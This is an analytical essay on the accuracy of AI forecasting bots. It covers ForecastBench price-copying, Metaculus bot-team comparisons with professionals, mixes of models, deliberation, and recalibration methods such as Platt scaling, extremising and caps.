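ForecastBench comes closer to that test. For each question from a prediction market, its organisers include in the prompt the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on these questions in August 2026. He cites Good Judgment's finding that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

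Copying would produce a correlation that high, but the correlation doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. Many questions are also nearly settled by the time models see them. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would be close to the price on those. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell what their models saw.

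The organisers' own models provide better evidence, because they answered the same questions with and without the price. On the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50, their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and submitting it unchanged would have scored higher still, at 70.9. But these models had no web search, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model with access to the news would do without a price.

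Few of the systems that outside teams entered did better than copying the price. On the August leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than 70.9, the score a forecaster would have got by using the price alone. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points above that, and the best AI system scored 5.7 points above it.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did demonstrably better. That comparison is too harsh, because ForecastBench's scoring uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (Brier score 0.077 versus 0.084). Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the older price.

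When several models start from the same price, averaging their forecasts can look like the wisdom of crowds even if it only recovers that price. Suppose each model takes a price with a Brier score of 0.084 and adds its own random error, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each model's expected score is 0.084 + 0.10², or 0.094. Averaging four models cuts the added part to a quarter, for a score of about 0.087, and averaging a hundred brings the score almost back to 0.084.

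## Larger crowds, varied crowds and recalibration in bot tournaments

People who build forecasting bots commonly reduce error by combining more forecasts, combining forecasters that differ from one another, or adjusting the result with a formula. Only the formula can remove a directional error that every available model shares. Researchers have tried all three on resolved questions, many of them from Metaculus's bot tournaments.

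### Teams of up to 173 bots

After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions and compared teams of the highest-ranked bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 others. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and its score was

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

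Zero is a tie, and a score of −1 means that the bots gave the outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did.

The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and the best result came from a team of four. Scores fell for larger teams until they levelled off at around 50 bots. The differences among the small teams could be due to chance, since the ten-bot team's 95% interval extends 3.6 points either side of its score.

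These results might seem to show that shared error limits a crowd, but the early levelling-off is not evidence of that. If *k* equally good bots make mistakes with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the formula behind the effective number of forecasters gives their average mistake a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

As the team grows, this falls toward ρσ². Two bots achieve half of the possible improvement over one, four achieve three quarters and ten achieve nine tenths, whatever the correlation. The improvement would therefore level off just as quickly if the bots' errors were uncorrelated. Shared error determines how much error remains after that.

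Shared error also can't explain why the larger teams did worse, because the expression never rises as *k* grows. The likely cause is weaker members, since Metaculus added bots in order of rank. But shared error affects how much weakness a team can tolerate. If a user averages a strong bot with a weaker one whose typical mistake is *r* times as large, the average beats the strong bot alone only if

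*r*² + 2ρ*r* < 3.

If two bots make uncorrelated errors, the equal-weight average of their forecasts is more accurate than the stronger bot alone as long as the weaker bot's typical error is less than 1.73 times the stronger bot's. The limit falls to 1.11 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

The bots in the largest teams may also have been more alike. More than 60 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own and shared one prompt, and eleven of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Drawing teams of different sizes at random from bots of similar accuracy would separate the effect of size from the effect of weaker members.

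Repeated runs of one model come close to that test, because every run is equally skilled. On ForecastBench questions, a single run of Alur and colleagues' forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten runs had a score of 0.1140. If the variation between runs is independent, averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of it, so averaging an unlimited number would only lower the score to about 0.1135. The remaining score comes from luck and the model's consistent mistakes.

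They also had a language model read the ten forecasts with their reasoning and write a final one. This did worse than the plain average (0.1168), and they found that such models give too much weight to outliers. Another version looked for disagreements among the ten runs, searched for facts that might settle them, and changed the average only when its confidence was high. It scored 0.1125. This procedure helps with errors that only some of the runs make, but a mistake shared by all ten produces no disagreement to investigate.

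### The gap to professional forecasters

Whatever errors the bots share, they have improved quickly. The table gives the scores of Metaculus's bot team against its professionals in five tournaments.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
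| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from a tie. The change is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two tournaments used different questions.

The near-tie is partly due to the bots' score of +3.47 on questions about quantities. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, the bots scored −2.51, compared with −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot.

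Shared errors have therefore not prevented rapid progress, but we can't tell from the scores whether those errors have shrunk. Better research or less random variation could have produced the same improvement. The score also compares bots with people, so any bias they share largely cancels out. Publishing the average signed error for each tournament would resolve whether the shared errors have shrunk.

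### Choosing five forecasts from five models

If one model's forecasts are too similar, a user can try to vary them. Lu and Zhang did this by making a separate forecast from each news article. Aitchison and colleagues used different models instead, and asked which mix is best when each question gets only five forecasts.

The study used 113 yes-or-no questions from the Metaculus tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The candidate models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b given extra training on forecasting questions. Each model forecast every question three times, using research collected in advance.

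To measure how much two models disagree, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the models give probabilities *p* and *r*, with a midpoint *m* = (*p* + *r*)/2, it is

JS(*p*, *r*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*r*‖*m*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the simulated-world tests. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80 have a divergence of 0.035 bits. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.21 are equally far apart in percentage points, but their divergence is 0.089 bits, because the measure gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%.

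On average across the questions, GPT-5 and Kimi were close to Gemini, while Grok and the specially trained model were further away. The measure doesn't use outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a model corrects the others' mistakes or adds its own.

The researchers then scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models with at most three from any one model. They used Metaculus's baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete certainty in the right answer. The best mix used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To see how much each model mattered, they compared this mix with the best mix that excluded that model.

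| Model | Forecasts in the best mix | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok was the third most accurate model, but no other candidate made similar forecasts with similar accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini were easy to replace because each could stand in for the other. The test removed only one model at a time, so it doesn't show that a team could do without both. The result fits Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, in which a group's error depends on how much its members' forecasts differ as well as how accurate they are.

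The differences are small. A gain of 1.7 points equals giving the actual outcome about 1.2% more probability, such as 0.708 instead of 0.700. The gain could also come from very few questions. Raising the probability of the actual outcome from 0.10 to 0.20 on one question adds 100 points to its score, or 0.9 points to the average over 113 questions, so two such questions would account for Grok's entire contribution.

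Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they describe the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the differences. But the ranking is uncertain too, because they chose the best of 101 mixes and measured its advantage on the same questions. It would be fairer to choose the mix on one tournament and score it on the next.

The method also favours variety. Aitchison and colleagues report that the best mix never takes all its forecasts from one model, but the limit of three forecasts per model had already ruled that out. They also averaged all three of each model's forecasts, then weighted that average by the model's share of the mix. A "five-forecast" mix of four models therefore drew on twelve forecasts, while a mix of two models drew on six. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from this extra averaging.

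All four researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company whose bot came fourth in the spring 2026 tournament. The specially trained model is Mantic's own, and it has the largest share of the best mix. This commercial interest is another reason to want an independent test.

Evidence from the tournaments is mixed. The best open-source bot in spring 2026, nostreambot, finished eleventh. It includes Grok because Grok's forecasts differ from those of other models. But *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus' survey of bot makers after the same tournament, found that bots that combined several models scored no better than the rest (*r* = −0.10). With 41 bots, the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to +0.2, and the bots also differed in many other ways.

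### Letting the models discuss their forecasts

Models can also read one another's reasoning before settling on a forecast. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from the same tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Some groups contained all three models, and others contained three copies of one. Each model forecast alone, read the other members' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss (here −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome).

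| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%, while the identical groups became slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for four comparisons. The difference between mixed and identical groups is more relevant than the individual changes. Mixed groups gained 0.040 more when all members had the same information (about two and a half standard errors) and 0.030 more when members had different information (about one standard error).

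Gemini accounts for most of the decline in the identical groups. Its log loss rose by 0.052 when all three copies had the same information, while GPT-5's and Claude's hardly changed. Gemini was also the least accurate of the three. The mixed groups may therefore have improved because a weaker model learned from stronger ones, rather than because the models' different mistakes cancelled out.

Much of the benefit of mixing came before any discussion. The mixed groups' first forecasts were better than the identical groups' by 0.024 with the same information and by 0.042 with different information. A user who knew which model was best might not have needed a mixed group. Three copies of Claude had a log loss of about 0.44 before discussion, lower than any mixed group's, although they answered only a third of the questions.

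Discussion may also leave an error that every member shares untouched, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found with copies of the same model.

### Correcting hedging and a lean

Recalibration doesn't need any of the models to be right. It compares past forecasts with outcomes and adjusts new forecasts accordingly. The most common formula, Platt scaling, works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The adjusted forecast *p*′ satisfies

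logit(*p*′) = *a* · logit(*p*) + *b*.

The number *a* corrects hedging. A value above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. The number *b* corrects a directional lean by moving every forecast up or down. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 leaves the forecasts unchanged.

The wrong correction can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model gives 60% to events that happen 45% of the time. The log-odds of 0.60 are 0.405.

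- With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the new log-odds are 0.608 and the forecast becomes 0.65, further from 0.45.
- With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.6, the new log-odds are −0.195 and the forecast becomes 0.45.

The first correction raises the expected Brier score on these events from 0.270 to about 0.287, and the second lowers it to 0.248. A model that leans toward yes will often give an event a probability on the wrong side of 50%, and extremising then increases the error.

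One group of forecasts isn't enough to determine both numbers. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.81, a forecast of 0.60 also becomes 0.45. But the two solutions differ for other forecasts. Events to which the model gives 20% should happen about 12% of the time if it has only a lean, and about 5% of the time if it also hedges. Fitting the formula therefore requires resolved questions across the range of forecasts.

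The correction can be worthwhile. In a review of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores in two of its quarterly tournaments by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. These averages don't separate the effects of Platt scaling's two parameters, so they can't show whether the bots were mainly hedging or leaning.

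### When the share of yes answers changes

A value of *b* from one set of questions may be wrong for the next, because it reflects both the model's own lean and how often those questions resolved yes. About 20% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's tournaments resolved yes in the second quarter of 2025, and 33% did in spring 2026.

Suppose that a bot's forecasts for events that happen are distributed in the same way in both tournaments, and that its forecasts for events that don't happen are too. The only thing that changes is how many events of each kind there are. The odds of yes behind any given forecast then rise by a factor of

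(0.33/0.67) / (0.20/0.80) = 1.97,

so the correct value of *b* rises by ln 1.97, or 0.68. If *b* = −0.6 was right in the first tournament, the right value in the second is +0.08. Events to which the bot gives 60% now happen 62% of the time instead of 45%. The old correction would still lower the forecast to 45%, turning an almost perfect forecast into one that is 17 points too low.

The correction would carry over better if the bot raised its forecasts to reflect the likelier events in the new questions. A user can't tell in advance how much a particular bot will raise them.

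A single tournament also gives an imprecise estimate of *b*. If a forecaster's average *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.15, the standard error of *b* over 100 independent questions is about 1/√(100 × 0.15), or 0.26, even when *a* is known. The 95% interval then extends about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, which is nearly as large as the correction in the example. The interval is wider if some questions depend on the same event.

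Asking each question both ways avoids this problem for a bias toward yes, because it requires no past outcomes. It does not correct an exaggerated expectation of change.

### Bridgewater's correction for hedging

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater use Platt scaling as the last step of their AIA Forecaster. To avoid fitting the formula too closely to one benchmark, they don't estimate *a* or *b* from it. They set *a* to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, and leave out *b*. The correction turns 0.60 into 0.67, 0.20 into 0.08 and 0.95 into 0.994.

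| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on a different dataset | 0.1104 |

The fitted versions score each question with a formula fitted either without that question or on the other dataset. Fitting on different questions improved the score less than two thirds as much as the fixed value did, which is some evidence that corrections don't transfer well. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the complete system, which also includes the model that investigates disagreements, has the same published score of 0.1076. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that step.

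Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge because they are trained on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers describe models giving a 60% chance to events with a true probability of 85%. Their two published examples are less convincing. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, after finding that it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but that doesn't make 60% too cautious. In the other, o3 gave a 97% chance that César Cielo's world record for the 50-metre freestyle would survive another month. That month included the Paris Olympics, so a 3% chance of a new record was not obviously too high.

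Human results also suggest that training is not the whole explanation. On the same benchmark, the best value of *a* was 1.72 for the superforecasters, almost the same as √3, and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Nobody trained the superforecasters on ratings of their answers, but their median forecasts were also too close to 50%.

Averaging forecasts can produce this caution even if no individual forecaster hedges. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two people each have an independent piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to 49/9, a probability of 84%. The average of the two forecasts is only 70%. Raising the odds of that average to the power √3 gives 81%, close to the correct 84%.

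But if both people have read the same article, 70% is already right and the correction makes it 11 points too high. Extremising is therefore harder to justify for a crowd of models that share their sources. The best value of *a* depends on how much each member hedges and how much separate evidence the members have.

A correction without *b* can still lower the average forecast. Extremising lowers more forecasts than it raises when most are below 50%, as they usually are on questions that mostly resolve no. This may shrink a positive average signed error, even though the formula treats yes and no alike. On questions that mostly resolve yes, the same formula would tend to raise the average.

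### Limits on extreme forecasts

Some bot makers do the opposite of extremising and cap their forecasts, for example by never going below 5% or above 95%. Aitchison and colleagues applied those limits to their mixes. Metaculus's logarithmic scoring makes caps attractive. If a bot gives 99% to the wrong answer, a 95% cap raises its score by 100 × ln(0.05/0.01), or 161 points. If the answer is right, the cap lowers the score by 100 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 4 points. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score on its 99% forecasts if more than 2.5% of them are wrong.

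Metaculus found that capping was associated with better scores among prize winners in its autumn 2025 tournament (*r* = +0.48). Metaculus suggests that a nearly certain bot can lose a season's gains through a single misreading or outdated news story. The association disappeared in spring 2026 (*r* = −0.03), when bots that extremised did somewhat worse than others (*r* = −0.30). None of the spring results was statistically significant after Metaculus allowed for testing 33 features.

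Bots may need both corrections, one for moderate forecasts and the other for extreme ones. A model can be too cautious at 60% and still misread one in twenty of the questions on which its forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Platt scaling with *a* above 1 can't fix both problems, because it also moves forecasts of 95% closer to certainty.

In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, several bot makers report trying extremising and giving it up, while another found recalibration valuable. One came 20th in the autumn tournament and dropped to about 63rd after adding extremising, but also made several other changes. Another starts each forecast from a historical base rate and limits how far the language model can move it. This could reduce a lean toward yes or toward change without estimating *b*, if the base rate comes from comparable events.

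### Prompts that favour the status quo

Bot makers can also try to correct a directional error through the prompt. Metaculus instructs its own bots to state how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the question could resolve no, and one way it could resolve yes. The prompt then adds a sentence about favouring the status quo, on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly.

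Metaculus gives every model on its leaderboard the same prompt. That helps when comparing accuracy, but each forecast reflects both the model and the instruction in the prompt. A model whose average signed error is zero with this prompt could lean toward change without it. If the error is still positive with the prompt, the model's lean without it is probably larger. Models may also respond to the instruction to different degrees, so a ranking of their leans could partly reflect how closely they follow it.

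Nobody knows how much the sentence changes forecasts. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by only a few points in Cho and Koshiyama's test, and Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to stop hedging.

The instruction could also create a shared error. It is in the prompt for all of Metaculus's bots, some outside bot makers start from Metaculus's template, and Schneider and Schramm used a modified version in their experiment. In an unusually eventful period, all of these forecasters could underestimate how much would change. One participant in the spring tournament instead told a bot to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades.

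To measure how far the models lean without the instruction, researchers could run the same models on the same questions with and without it. For half of the questions, yes should mean that things stay as they are, such as whether a minister will still be in office. If the instruction works as intended, it should raise forecasts on those questions and lower them on the others. If it lowers both, it is making the models favour no regardless of the status quo.
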